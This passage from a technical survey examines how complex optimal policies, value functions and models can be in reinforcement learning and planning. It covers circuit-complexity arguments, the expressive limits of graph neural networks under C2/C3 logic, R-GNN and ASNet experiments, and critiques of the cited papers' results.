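The same paper also reports results for 1,000 random environments, generated to test whether its example was exceptional. These environments were on the same line, with a horizon of 10 and at most four linear pieces per transition function. In 8.6 percent of them, the optimal policy had more than 100 pieces. With a second generator, designed to produce more fluctuation, 68.7 percent had optimal policies with more than 1,000 pieces. The first figure is the better guide to how often complicated policies arise by chance, and it suggests that they are neither extremely rare nor typical, at least on a line.

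They also trained DQN, a standard algorithm for learning Q-functions, on one environment whose optimal policy has 765 pieces and whose optimal Q-function has about 40,000. DQN did not find a near-optimal policy even with 16,384 hidden units and a million trajectories. They attribute this to a lack of expressive power, but the number of pieces is not enough to establish that. A single hidden layer of 16,384 units cannot match 40,000 pieces exactly, but it can easily produce a function that switches between two actions 764 times. So some setting of the weights gives the optimal policy, but training did not find it.

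### Adding a few steps of planning

If the model is simple and the Q-function is not, an agent can use the model to make up for a poor Q-function. BOOTS, Dong and colleagues' version of this idea, first runs any algorithm that learns a Q-function and fits a model to the data collected. At test time, it simulates sequences of k actions from each state the agent reaches, and scores each sequence by adding its predicted rewards to the Q-value of the state where it ends. The agent takes the first action of the highest-scoring sequence and then plans again.

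In the doubling environment, simulating k steps moves the important digit k places to the left, so the Q-function can be coarser by a factor of 2^k. For H = 10 and k = 3, a Q-function with 256 pieces is enough for optimal behaviour, while the policy itself has 2,048. But a planner that tries every action sequence has to simulate about 2^k of them, so using the smaller Q-function increases the running time.

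Three steps of planning with a learned model gave near-optimal reward on the random environment where DQN had failed. Further experiments used four steps (k = 4) on simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with an approximate search instead of full enumeration. Planning clearly improved results on Humanoid, a walking human figure, where one version beat the best earlier method. It also helped on the four-legged Ant, but made little difference on simpler bodies.

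These gains don't show that the original networks were too small. In the BOOTS paper's experiments on several harder tasks, including turning a cube in a robot hand, an ordinary network reached the best known performance when it had enough training data. BOOTS reached it with less data but did not improve the final result. The paper reports no realistic environment in which a large enough network could not represent the optimal Q-function.

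### Circuits of constant depth

Counting straight pieces makes little sense when a state is something like a set of atoms. Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023), in *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, measured complexity with logic circuits instead. They used the class AC0, which contains the functions that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can compute with polynomially many gates and a fixed number of layers. Each AND or OR gate may have any number of inputs. AC0 circuits can add two numbers, but they cannot compute parity, which is whether a string contains an odd number of 1s.

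The paper's first example is an environment based on parity. The state is a string of n bits, each action flips two of them, and the agent earns a reward when every bit is 0. One action is enough to reach the reward from 1100, but no sequence of actions reaches it from 1110, because flipping two bits never makes an odd number of 1s even. The model is in AC0, since each new bit depends only on the old bit and on whether the action names its position, but the value function is not, because it is positive exactly when the number of 1s is even.

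A good policy is easy all the same: flip any two 1s. If the number of 1s is odd, every action is equally useless.

The same is true of their larger family, the majority MDPs. Here a pointer moves along a string of bits, and at each position the agent may flip the bit before moving on. To reach a particular target string, the agent only has to flip each bit that differs from the target, but the value of the initial state depends on how many bits differ. With seven bits, the value is 8 minus the number of wrong bits, so computing it reveals whether most bits are wrong. AC0 circuits cannot compute this majority function either. Zhu and colleagues also prove the result for most environments in which flips work only under a randomly chosen condition, but leave open whether it holds for most randomly sampled MDPs.

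The obstacle is smaller for neural networks because a unit adds up its inputs and so can count. The class TC0 adds majority gates to AC0. Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width can compute the majority function. Such networks can therefore represent the model, the policy and the value function of every majority MDP.

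### Environments where even the first action is hard

Feng and Zhong looked for an environment with simple rules whose best actions these networks could not represent. They used 3SAT again, this time as a task with rewards. The state contains a formula, an assignment of true or false to its variables, and a step counter. At the first step, the agent can give up and earn 0.5, or try. If it tries, it sets the variables one at a time and earns 1 if the finished assignment makes the formula true, and nothing otherwise.

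The model is in AC0, because a circuit can look up the three literals of every clause in parallel, join each three with an OR gate, and feed the results into one AND gate. But trying is the optimal first action if and only if the formula is satisfiable, so computing the optimal action or the value function is NP-complete. If TC0 and NP are different, as nearly everyone believes, no network with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width can represent either function. This result also covers Transformers, and it assumes that the network stores each number with a realistic, logarithmic number of bits. Assuming that TC0 and NP are different is weaker than the assumption behind the earlier 3SAT theorem, but the conclusion is also narrower, since it leaves out networks whose depth grows with the problem.

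Settling for a near-optimal policy does not avoid the difficulty in the worst case. Always giving up guarantees half of the best possible reward. To guarantee more than half on every formula, a deterministic policy would have to try on every satisfiable formula and give up on all the others, so choosing its first action would solve 3SAT. The average case may be much easier, because the formulas have as many clauses as variables, and random formulas in this proportion are nearly always easy to satisfy.

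Nor does a simple model make the planning quick, because the agent still has to search for an assignment.

### When the policy is simple and the value is not

The second environment in the same paper shows that an optimal policy can be simpler to represent than its value function. The state contains a logic circuit with n gates, whose outputs are unknown at first. Each action evaluates one gate, provided that its inputs are known. The agent earns a reward of 1 if the last gate outputs 1. If this reward counts once, at the end, an optimal policy can evaluate any gate that is ready, and an AC0 circuit can find such a gate.

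The value of the initial state is the output of the circuit. Computing it is P-complete, meaning it takes polynomial time but is as hard as any problem in P. Researchers widely believe that such problems cannot be solved quickly by splitting them into many parallel parts. If TC0 differs from P, no network with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width can represent this value function.

| Environment | Model | Optimal policy | Optimal value function |
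|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling (Dong and colleagues) | at most 3 pieces per action | 2^(H+1) pieces | fractal |
| Majority (Zhu and colleagues) | in AC0 | simple rule | outside AC0, but within reach of shallow networks |
| 3SAT with rewards (Feng and Zhong) | in AC0 | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Evaluating a circuit (Feng and Zhong) | in AC0 | in AC0 | P-complete |

Feng and Zhong also prove that, if the number of actions is polynomial, the exact optimal value function is never much easier to compute than an optimal policy. This is because an agent that has the optimal Q-values only needs to compare them and take the action with the largest value.

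However, a hard optimal value function doesn't rule out a simple greedy policy, because a greedy policy doesn't need exact values. In the circuit environment, the policy could move to the state with the fewest unknown gates. That count is unrelated to the final reward, but it leads to the right actions. The formula 2n + H for clearing a block is also inexact.

A policy can also be simpler than the model. A thermostat can follow the rule "heat when the room is below 18 degrees", although predicting the temperature would require a model of the weather and the building. Feng and Zhong think environments with complex transitions and trivial rewards are probably not typical. That may be true of benchmarks, but many real environments contain a lot of detail that is irrelevant to the task.

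### Measurements on simulated robots

Both groups looked for the same ordering in MuJoCo. Zhu and colleagues trained an agent in each of five environments and recorded its behaviour. They fitted small networks, typically with two hidden layers of 32 units, to the transitions, the rewards and the agent's Q-values. To make the errors comparable, they divided each squared error by the average square of the target. In all five environments, the error was much larger for the Q-values than for the transitions and rewards.

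Feng and Zhong repeated the comparison in four environments with up to 300,000 samples, and added the policy. They measured each error relative to its target's standard deviation, which is fairer because a large constant part no longer makes a target look easy to approximate. The Q-function again had the largest error, followed by the policy, then the transitions and rewards.

The ordering is consistent, but it is weak evidence about what networks can represent. The "optimal" functions came from trained agents. In the main experiment of Zhu and colleagues, a neural network had produced the Q-values, so a network of that size can certainly represent them. The comparison may also unfairly favor the transitions, because robots move little between time steps and a network that copies its input already predicts fairly well. The error in a single predicted step also differs from the error in a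 planner's predictions after many steps.

### When the model is learned and wrong

In the doubling environment, an error in the agent's estimate of s doubles at every simulated step, so an error of 0.001 exceeds 0.5 after nine steps. Planning H steps ahead requires knowing the state and the rules to about H binary digits. An agent that learns the model from data must therefore learn it very precisely, even though the model has few parts.

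The robot experiments support the same conclusion. On Humanoid, Dong and colleagues found that planning somewhat further ahead earned slightly more reward, but planning 16 steps ahead did not work well, probably because the learned model's errors accumulated. When they replaced the learned model with the true simulator, planning helped in most of the environments, including some where it had helped little with the learned model.

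In a STRIPS model, by contrast, one missing precondition can ruin a plan, but small inaccuracies do not build up. If pickup lacks the precondition handempty, for instance, a planner might produce a plan in which the gripper lifts a second block while still holding the first.

More recently, Gupta, Pallagani and colleagues (2026) tried learned transition models on standard planning domains in *On Sample-Efficient Generalized Planning via Learned Transition Models*. They trained models to predict the next state on an expert's plan from the current state and the goal. They described each state by a list of numbers that is the same length however many objects there are. At test time, their system generates every legal successor and moves to the one closest to the prediction. In Blocksworld, they trained on nine instances with 4 to 7 blocks and tested on instances with 9 to 17.

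For each domain, the table compares the share of larger instances that their best model solved with the best result of a Transformer that predicts actions. Fritzsche, Gestrin and Seipp had designed this Transformer to ignore object names.

| Domain | Best learned transition model | Transformer that predicts actions |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| VisitAll (visit every cell of a grid) | 1.00 | 0.64 |
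| Gripper | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Logistics (deliver packages by truck and plane) | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The transition models were also much smaller. The neural versions had 1 to 2 million parameters, compared with an estimated 25 to 35 million for the Transformer. But no single model achieved all of the scores in the table. The decision-tree model that scored highest in Blocksworld and VisitAll solved none of the larger Gripper instances. (The paper gives the Gripper score of 0.42 as 0.25 elsewhere.) In Logistics, a conventional planner that looks for shortest plans solved 26 percent of the larger instances within a minute.

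Gupta and colleagues conclude that learning how the domain works helps more with larger instances than using a bigger network does, but their design makes this hard to establish. An ordinary transition model predicts the result of taking a given action in a given state, so a planner can use it to compare actions. Their model receives no action and predicts the state an expert would reach next, which makes it closer to a policy that outputs the next state instead of an action.

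The description of the state may also explain much of the advantage. With the same prediction task but a fixed slot in the input for each object, the models solved at most 16 percent of the larger instances in any domain. The main comparison does not include a test that predicts actions from the better description, which would have separated the two explanations. The experiment also does not measure the effect of errors in the action rules. The legal successors always came from the true rules, so a bad prediction could lead to a poor move but never to an illegal one.

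## How many objects a network can relate at once

A network that reserves one input slot for each object cannot handle a state with more objects than slots. Graph neural networks (GNNs) can handle any number of objects, but they store one vector per object, so they have no place to record a fact about two or three particular objects together. This doesn't matter in some domains, but in others no choice of weights gives a correct policy.

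### Messages between objects

In the relational GNN that Ståhlberg and colleagues used in 2021, each object has a vector of 32 numbers. In each layer, every true atom produces one message for each object it contains. For on(c,b), a small network for the predicate "on" takes the vectors of c and b and computes one message for c and another for b. The GNN pools each object's incoming messages by adding them or taking an approximate maximum. A second small network combines the result with the object's old vector to produce the new one. After 30 layers, the GNN adds the vectors of all objects and converts the sum into an estimated distance to the goal.

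The goal enters the network as extra atoms. If the goal is on(a,b), the input contains on_g(a,b), where on_g is a separate predicate with its own small network.

The network applies the same weights to every atom of a predicate, so it can process a state with five blocks or five hundred. Object names don't affect its output. But if two objects start with the same vector and always receive the same messages, the network cannot distinguish them.

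### A colouring test

The Weisfeiler-Leman test, an older procedure, shows which objects these are. It first colours each node of a graph by type. In each round, it recolours every node based on the node's old colour and how many neighbours of each colour it has. It stops when a round splits no group of same-coloured nodes. Two graphs are different if they end up with different numbers of nodes of any colour, but if the numbers match, the graphs may be the same or may differ in a way the test misses.

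It does not distinguish two states of a small delivery problem. Package p1 is in truck t1 and package p2 is in truck t2. The goal is to have p1 at location l1 and p2 at location l2.

- In state A, t1 is at l1 and t2 is at l2. Unloading both packages reaches the goal in two actions.
- In state B, t1 is at l2 and t2 is at l1. Both trucks must drive before they unload, which takes four actions.

The test starts with three colours, for packages, trucks and locations. In both states, each truck holds one package and stands at its own location, and each package has its own goal location. The two packages therefore get the same colour in every round, as do the two trucks and the two locations, so both states end with two objects of each colour. If we draw the objects as dots and the atoms (including the goal atoms) as lines, A is two separate triangles and B is a ring of six dots. The states differ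 only in how the lines connect the dots, which can't be detected from any single object's neighbours.

The same argument applies to each layer of a GNN. If objects of the same type start with the same vector, they receive the same messages in both states, so their vectors remain equal. The final sums are then equal too, and the network must give the same value to a state two actions from the goal and a state four actions from it.

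A greedy policy could still make the right move here because it evaluates the successor states. After p1 has left the truck, comparing p1's location with its goal involves only two objects. After a drive, however, the package is still in the truck, so judging whether the truck went to the right place again involves three objects.

### Two variables and counting

The logic C2 describes the same limit more generally. It consists of the formulas of first-order logic that use at most two variables, together with quantifiers such as "there are at least five objects x such that...". A formula may use a variable again when its old value no longer matters. "There is a path of two steps from x to a target" needs only two variables:

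∃y (E(x,y) ∧ ∃x (E(y,x) ∧ T(x)))

The second ∃x overwrites the starting point, which the formula no longer needs. The following sentence is true in state A and false in state B:

∃p ∃t ∃l (in(p,t) ∧ at(t,l) ∧ at_g(p,l))

Stating that some package is in a truck at the package's goal takes three variables, which C3 allows. Two are not enough, because after moving from the package to its truck and from there to the truck's location, we still have to know which package we started with to check whether the location is its goal.

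Cai, Fürer and Immerman proved in 1992 that the colouring test fails to separate two graphs exactly when the graphs satisfy the same C2 sentences. A GNN whose nodes of the same type start with the same vector cannot separate graphs that the test fails to separate. A 2020 theorem by Barceló and colleagues, as Ståhlberg and colleagues state it, covers yes/no questions about a node that first-order logic can express. A standard GNN can answer such a question if and only if the question belongs to a restricted part of C2, in which each quantifier ranges only over neighbours. "Does x have a blue neighbour?" is in this part, but "Is there a blue node anywhere?" is not. If every layer also receives a summary of the whole graph, GNNs can answer every question in C2.

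These results guarantee only that suitable weights exist. They also apply to graphs with one kind of edge, but a planning state usually has several relations.

### The theory against eleven tasks

In 2021, Ståhlberg and colleagues tested whether this theory predicts which policies a network can learn. They chose eleven tasks, each with a single-atom goal, such as putting one block on another or moving one ball to one room. For six of the tasks, they wrote the optimal value function as a logical formula. Five of these formulas were in C2. The exception was the formula for Rovers, a task in which vehicles with different equipment collect samples on a planet.

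The test instances were larger than the training instances. In Miconic, an elevator domain, the training instances had up to 26 objects and the test instances had 38 to 92. The version that pools messages by an approximate maximum solved all 306 test problems, 300 of them with shortest plans. The six exceptions were all in Rovers, where it found shortest plans for the other 20 problems. Ståhlberg and colleagues point out that finding shortest plans is a stricter result than high coverage. A shortest plan allows no mistakes, and the optimal plans for the test set contain 1,462 actions in total.

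They also checked whether the networks had learned the quantities in the formulas, by fitting a linear function from the network's internal vectors to each quantity. The formula for putting block x on block y uses the number of blocks above x and the number above y. The fit was poor for the two numbers separately but good for their sum, which is all the value function needs. In VisitAll, the fit for the one hand-written quantity, the distance to the target, was poor on the larger test instances. The policy was still optimal there, so the network must have ranked the states correctly without getting the distances right.

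Rovers needs a third variable because each rover has its own map. If all vehicles can use the same roads, "x is k steps from the target" has a definition that passes from one location to the next:

P_k(x) = ∃y (E(x,y) ∧ P_{k−1}(y))

If rover r can only use certain roads, the definition has to carry r along:

P_k(r,x) = ∃y (can-traverse(r,x,y) ∧ P_{k−1}(r,y))

The atom can-traverse(r,x,y) brings three objects together in one message, but the calculated distance is specific to the pair of r and x, and the network has a vector only for each object individually. Each location's vector would therefore have to store a different distance for every rover.

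To test this explanation, Ståhlberg and colleagues made a simpler domain, Vacuum, in which robots must clean one dirty spot. They trained networks on three versions, with 20 test problems each. When all robots shared one map, the network solved all 20 with shortest plans. When each robot had its own map, it solved one, or four when that version was limited to at most five robots. So the difficulty comes from the separate maps rather than from having several robots. Five distances would fit into one vector, but the robots have no fixed names, so there is no obvious position in the vector for each robot's distance.

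### An objection from two objects

Chen (2025) argued in *Relational GNNs Cannot Learn C2 Features for Planning* that these networks cannot even express everything in C2. The counterexample uses two states of a problem with two objects, a and b, and one predicate, q. An action can add any atom of the form q(x,y), and the goal is to make both q(a,b) and q(b,a) true. In the first state, q(a,a) and q(b,b) are true, so the goal is two actions away. In the second, q(a,b) and q(b,a) are true, so the goal is already achieved.

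Two variables are enough to tell these states apart, with the sentence "some goal atom is not true":

∃x ∃y (q_g(x,y) ∧ ¬q(x,y))

The two states are harder to distinguish with the network than with a C2 formula. In both states, a and b each receive one message as the first argument of a q atom and one as the second. If a and b start with the same vector, these messages are the same in both states, and so are the messages from the goal atoms. A C2 formula can test whether q and q_g hold for the same pair of objects, but each message in the network comes from one atom and depends only on the vectors of that atom's objects. The theorem of Barceló and colleagues doesn't cover this case, because the relations in the network don't correspond to the edges of an ordinary graph.

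Chen checked the argument using the published code. Across 100,000 random settings of the weights, the outputs for the two states never differed by more than 1 percent. Chen then trained the network on only these two states, whose correct values are 2 and 0. During 10,000 training steps, the loss never fell below 1, which is the lowest possible loss for a network that gives both states the same value.

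A similar example can occur in Blocksworld, though not this exact one, because no block can be on itself. Suppose the goal is on(a,b) and on(c,d). In one state a is on b and c is on d, and in another a is on d and c is on b, with b and d on the table in both. The first state is a goal state and the second needs six actions. In both states, a and c are clear blocks that are on another block and must be on another block in the goal, so a network that gives all objects equal starting vectors cannot distinguish the two states.

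This conflict arises only when the goal has at least two atoms. With the single goal on(x,y), only x is in the first position of a goal atom and only y is in the second, so the network can mark both blocks in its first layer and then check whether an "on" atom connects them. All eleven tasks from 2021 had single-atom goals, so Chen's counterexample does not undermine those results, but it shows that the general explanation given for them, that relational GNNs can compute C2 features, was too broad.

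A second complication is that half of each starting vector in the 2021 network consisted of random numbers, so the objects did not start with equal vectors. In the first state of Chen's example, every q atom has the same vector in both positions, while in the second state the two vectors almost certainly differ, which a small network can detect. Chen's paper does not discuss these random numbers, and its results are what one would expect from code that starts all objects with the same vector, as the networks in the 2024 paper by Ståhlberg and colleagues do.

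Random numbers could in principle also help with the trucks, since they give each location a kind of name that the network can pass along and compare with the goal. They also weaken the original explanation for the failures in Rovers and Vacuum, because the theorem about C2 does not strictly apply to networks with random starting vectors. Those failures might be failures of training. Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2022), in *Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs*, note that random vectors are known to increase expressive power for instances of a fixed size, whereas a general policy has to work for all sizes. In Vacuum, training did not make good use of any expressive power the vectors added.

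A simple repair for Chen's example is to mark each goal atom in the input with one predicate if it is already true and another if it is not yet true. Both goal atoms then get the "not yet" predicate in the first state and the "already" predicate in the second, so the messages differ from the first layer on. The same repair distinguishes the Blocksworld pair. But it only compares a goal atom with the matching atom in the state. If a domain has two ordinary predicates p and r, and the right action depends on whether they hold for the same pair of objects, the network can again fail to distinguish states that need different actions.

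Another solution is to put all the information about a pair of objects in one place. In *Generalized Planning With Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Rivlin, Hazan and Karpas gave their network a graph with a node for every object and an edge between every two objects. They combined the state graph and the goal graph, so each edge carries both the facts and the goals about its two objects. Chen recommends this kind of encoding for C2 features, although it handles only predicates with at most two arguments.

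Relational GNNs still work well on Blocksworld with full goals, which Chen's argument does not explain. In the 2024 experiments, which used equal starting vectors, a plain relational GNN solved all 22 test problems with several towers. This is probably because a conflict requires nearly perfect symmetry. In most random instances the towers have different heights, which is enough for the network to tell the blocks apart.

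### The same network with a different objective

In 2022, Ståhlberg and colleagues moved from single-atom goals to standard benchmark problems, including some for which finding shortest plans is NP-hard. They kept essentially the same network and compared two training objectives. The first requires each state's value to be exactly one more than that of its best successor, which is true only of the optimal value function. The second requires the value to be *at least* one more. A greedy policy still reaches the goal, since the value drops with every step, but its plans may be longer than necessary.

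In Blocksworld, the network trained with the second objective solved all 20 test problems, while the one trained with the first solved none. Across all eight domains, the second objective led to 209 solved problems out of 269, and the first to 165. Both networks had the same architecture, so that architecture can represent a good policy for Blocksworld. The first network failed there because its training aimed at exact distances, which are hard to compute in Blocksworld. The second network's plans were only about 4 percent longer than optimal on the 13 Blocksworld problems that an optimal planner could solve within ten minutes.

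(The title describes this as learning "without supervision", but both objectives include terms that keep the learned value between the true distance and twice the true distance. The training program computed these distances by searching the small instances completely.)

Logistics remained difficult under either objective. In this domain, trucks move packages within cities and planes move them between cities. The location of a package inside a truck involves three objects (the package, the truck and the location), and its city involves a fourth. The greedy policy solved none of the 28 problems. Ståhlberg and colleagues then added *derived atoms* to the input, which state such facts directly as relations between two objects. They used four predicates: the city a package is in, the city it has to reach, the location of a package inside a truck, and the city of a package inside a truck.

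With the derived atoms, the greedy policy solved 4 of the 28 problems. It solved all 28 when the program also remembered every state it had visited and never returned to one. With this no-return rule but without the atoms, it solved 17. Ståhlberg and colleagues call the original failure purely logical, but the score of 4 suggests that expressive power was only part of the problem. Even with both the atoms and the rule, plans were more than five times as long as optimal on the problems where they could make the comparison. An agent that never repeats a state can reach the goal partly by exploring, and strictly speaking it is no longer following a reactive policy.

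Derived atoms also have drawbacks. Someone has to know which combinations of predicates matter in each domain. For Logistics, the four combinations came from earlier work on symbolic value functions. Derived atoms also enlarge the input, and a derived relation between locations can add 10,000 atoms to a state with 100 locations, which slows training and use.

### Vectors for pairs of objects

A more general remedy is to give the network vectors for groups of objects. Networks with a vector for every triple have the full power of C3, but 50 objects form 125,000 triples, and the number of messages grows with the fourth power of the number of objects.

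Ståhlberg and colleagues (2024) explain that pairs are enough if the network combines them in the right way. The corresponding colouring test gives each pair (u,v) a colour. In each round, it considers every possible choice of a third object w and records the colours of (u,w) and (w,v) *together*. In state A of the delivery problem, the same truck holds p1 and stands at its goal l1, whereas in state B one truck holds p1 and a different one stands at l1. The test picks up this difference when it colours the pair (p1,l1), so it separates the two states. It has the same expressive power as C3.

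A weaker version of the test lists the colours of all pairs (u,w) separately from the colours of all pairs (w,v). The lists show that some truck holds p1 and some truck stands at l1, which is true in both states. This version is only as powerful as C2, even though it uses pairs.

R-GNN[t], the architecture that Ståhlberg and colleagues propose, is the old relational GNN with a different input. Its "objects" are pairs of the original objects, and the number t controls how many extra atoms it receives. At t = 0 it receives none, and the program only rewrites each existing atom in terms of pairs. For an atom such as can-traverse(r,x,y), this already helps because it connects the pair (r,x) with (r,y), and these pairs can now store the distances for that particular rover. At t = 1, the program also adds an atom for every chain of two facts. Since p1 is in t1 and t1 is at l1, it adds an atom that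 connects (p1,t1), (t1,l1) and (p1,l1). Larger values of t add longer chains. Unlike with derived atoms, nobody has to specify which predicates to combine.

For any finite collection of formulas built by chaining relations in this way, some R-GNN[t] provably computes all of them, given enough layers and large enough vectors. These formulas are only part of C3, but they include "this key fits this lock", which requires the key and the lock to have the same shape.

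The experiments compared six designs. Three were the plain relational GNN, R-GNN[0] and R-GNN[1]. The fourth, the 2-GNN, also has a vector for each pair, but it has only the power of C2 because it imitates the weaker colouring test with two separate lists. The fifth used pairs and added every possible chain, whether or not any facts connected the objects. The sixth was the Edge Transformer, an existing design that also has a vector for each pair and uses attention to combine pairs through every possible third object. The table shows how many test problems each design solved. Only the first five of its seven domains need more than C2.

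| Domain (test problems) | Plain GNN | R-GNN[0] | R-GNN[1] | 2-GNN | Every chain | Edge Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics (20) | 10 | 9 | 20 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| VisitAll with coordinates (20) | 5 | 15 | 20 | 12 | 19 | 3 |
| Grid, with keys and locks (20) | 9 | 12 | 15 | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| Rovers (20) | 9 | 14 | 14 | not applicable | 11 | not applicable |
| Vacuum (20) | 20 | 20 | 20 | not applicable | 20 | not applicable |
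| Gripper (18) | 18 | 18 | 11 | 1 | 18 | 4 |
| Blocksworld, several towers (22) | 22 | 22 | 22 | 20 | 22 | 18 |

The Logistics results fit the theory well. The plain GNN and R-GNN[0] each solved about half of the problems, and adding the chains raised the score to 20 out of 20. The results on the obstacle grid with row and column coordinates also fit. To work out distances there, the cell (x,y) has to exchange information with the cell (x,y'), but no atom in the state contains x, y and y'. The plain GNN solved 60 percent of these problems, R-GNN[0] solved 81 percent and R-GNN[1] solved all of them. Without the chains, the network can only estimate distances as if there were no obstacles, which happens to work in some grids.

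In Vacuum, the difference shows up in plan length. The plain GNN solved every problem, but its plans averaged 215 actions, compared with 9 for R-GNN[0]. All these tests used the rule against returning to a visited state and allowed up to 1,000 steps, so a wandering robot could eventually reach the dirty spot. In the 2021 test, which counted only shortest plans, the same kind of network almost always failed.

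Expressive power does not explain the rest of the table. The Edge Transformer has the full power of C3, but it came last or joint last in four of the five domains in the table where it could run, including Blocksworld, where C2 is enough. Ståhlberg and colleagues suspect the cause is its attention mechanism, whose outputs depend on the number of objects and so may differ on larger instances from those seen in training. The design that uses every chain can express more than R-GNN[1] but solved fewer problems in four of the five C3 domains. It may be harder to learn which chains matter when most are irrelevant. Memory limits also meant that this design used vectors of half the length. The 2-GNN did worse than R-GNN[0] in every domain in the table where it could run, although both use pairs without chains. Ståhlberg and colleagues think R-GNN[0] benefits from sending fewer messages and having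 a separate small network for each predicate.

R-GNN[1] has to process many more messages per state, which may explain the drop in Gripper from 18 to 11. Every design was trained for twelve hours, so R-GNN[1] may not have finished learning. It also did not fully solve Grid or Rovers. The 2024 networks learned from exact shortest distances, which are NP-hard to compute in Grid, so the training objective may have limited them there, as it did in Blocksworld in 2022. Each result comes from the network with the lowest validation loss out of three trained, and differences of one or two problems mean little.

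### Symbolic policies with the same gap

Systems that learn readable rules have the same limit if they build their features from the domain's predicates with a description logic, because most description logics lie within C2. *Symmetries and Expressive Requirements for Learning General Policies* (Drexler, Ståhlberg and colleagues, 2024) points out that these systems and GNNs have similar expressive limits.

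The gap is easy to observe in the learner that Bonet and Geffner presented in 2025. It generates a large pool of candidate features, such as "the number of blocks above x". Then it takes plans from a conventional planner and looks for a small set of features whose changes distinguish the steps in these plans from bad steps. A rule in such a policy selects a step by what it changes, for example "n decreases". If a step in a plan changes no feature in the pool, no rule over that pool can select it, and the learner reports a failure.

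The experiments covered 34 domains, some of them variants of one another. The learner found a policy that solved all the training instances in 20 domains and ran out of time in three. In the other 11, it failed because a step in a plan changed no feature. These 11 included Logistics and Rovers, even though Rovers had a pool of about 190,000 features.

The learner did find policies for two restricted versions of Logistics, one with a single truck and one with a single package, and these policies solved all the larger test instances (55 and 420, respectively). The version with one package shows how a restriction can remove the need for a variable. If there is only one package, "the package is in a truck at its goal" means the same as "some truck that holds a package is at the goal of a package". The second statement needs only two variables, because it doesn't have to check that both mentions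 refer to the same package. With two packages, the second statement is true in both state A and state B. This also explains how the GNN of 2021 could solve Logistics perfectly with a single goal atom, while later versions struggled with several packages.

The 11 failures do not prove that 11 domains lie outside C2, because the pool contains only features up to a certain complexity. The missing feature might be in C2 but too complex for the pool. Bonet and Geffner believe that a larger pool would not help in most of these domains, but they do not prove it. The learner also depends on the plans it receives, and a different plan might have avoided the problematic step.

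It is also unclear how much more than C2 the standard domains require. Ståhlberg and colleagues take the results of Horčík and Šír, in *Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks in Planning Domains* (2024), and those of Drexler and colleagues as a sign that C3 is sufficient for most planning domains, though many need only part of it. In Ståhlberg and colleagues' own experiments, no domain they tried benefited from a value of t above 1, which is consistent with this reading.

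## How many layers a decision needs

A network can have vectors for all the right groups of objects and still fail because a relevant fact is too far away. In each layer of a relational GNN, messages pass only between objects that share an atom, so information travels one step per layer. After L layers, an object's vector is unaffected by anything more than L steps away.

### A road one step too long

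Suppose a robot stands at a junction m, where two one-way roads begin. The left road runs through l1, l2, l3 and l4 to l5, and the right road runs through r1, r2, r3 and r4 to r5. The goal is either l5 or r5. The robot can't turn back, so its only decision is which road to take. A three-layer network computes a vector for every location, scores l1 and r1 from their vectors, and sends the robot to the one with the higher score.

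If the goal is l5, the input marks only that location. The first layer carries the mark to l4, the second to l3 and the third to l2, so it doesn't reach the vector of l1. Since everything within three steps of l1 looks just like everything within three steps of r1, the two locations get the same score, whatever the weights. If both goals are equally common, the robot is right half the time. A fourth layer would fix this, but the network would then fail on roads with six locations.

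Some networks reach further than their number of layers suggests. The GNN of Ståhlberg and colleagues adds up the vectors of all objects at the end, so it is enough for a location halfway between the robot and the goal to receive information from both. This roughly doubles the distance the network can cover, to about 60 roads for 30 layers, but the limit is still fixed.

### Action Schema Networks

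*Action Schema Networks* (Toyer et al., 2017) describes this limit as a fixed receptive field in a network built from a planning domain. An Action Schema Network, or ASNet, alternates between layers with a small module for each concrete action and layers with one for each atom. An action's module exchanges information only with the modules for atoms in that action's preconditions and effects. Like a relational GNN, a trained ASNet can run on any instance of its domain.

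A longer paper, *ASNets* (2019), tested the limit on pairs of one-way roads with one to five locations each, using networks with one to four atom layers. In all 20 combinations, networks with at least as many atom layers as each road had locations succeeded in 30 of 30 runs. Those with fewer layers succeeded in 14 of 30, about as often as guessing would. The networks were tested on the same problems they were trained on, so the failures were not caused by poor generalization.

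ASNets avoid this limit with two extra inputs. One comes from LM-cut, a planning heuristic that ignores deletions, as the FF heuristic does. It finds sets of actions such that every plan for this simplified problem must use at least one action from each set. Each action's module receives three bits, which indicate whether the action is the only member of some set, belongs to a larger set, or belongs to none. On the two roads with goal l5, every plan must include the drive from m to l1, so it forms a set on its own. The drive to r1 belongs to no set, so the first layer's input is enough to identify the correct drive.

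The other input counts how often the agent has taken each action, which helps it break out of loops. An ASNet with both inputs is not strictly a reactive policy, because the counts are a form of memory and LM-cut requires a planner's calculation in every state, which takes longer in larger instances.

The table shows how many test problems the networks solved with and without these inputs. In Gold Miner, an agent digs through a grid of rock to reach gold. In Matching Blocksworld, there are two grippers, and using the wrong one on a block damages it so that nothing can go on top of it. In Triangle Tireworld, a car may get a flat tyre on any move, and only some places have spares.

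| Network | Gold Miner (21) | Matching Blocksworld (30) | Blocksworld (30) | Triangle Tireworld (17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two atom layers, both inputs | 19 | 26 | 30 | 17 |
| Without LM-cut | 13 | 25 | 30 | 17 |
| Without action counts | 5 | 26 | 30 | 17 |
| Without either | 0 | 7 | 24 | 17 |
| One atom layer, both inputs | 21 | 5 | 0 | 17 |
| Three atom layers, both inputs | 19 | 30 | 30 | 17 |

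Without the extra inputs, the agent in Gold Miner cannot "see" the gold from where it stands, and it solves no problems. But the inputs do not replace depth in every domain. A one-layer network with both of them solved none of the 30 Blocksworld problems, and a greedy search guided only by LM-cut solved 2.

A two-layer network without the extra inputs solved 24 problems with 35 or 50 blocks. Toyer and colleagues suggest this worked because a tower with a misplaced block usually has another one near the top, so the network can start taking the tower apart without seeing all of it. The network can fail when the top few blocks sit on the right blocks but one further down is wrong. Some trained networks got stuck in loops on such towers even with the extra inputs. After longer training on more problems, a two-layer ASNet with both extra inputs solved all 18,300 instances of a larger test.

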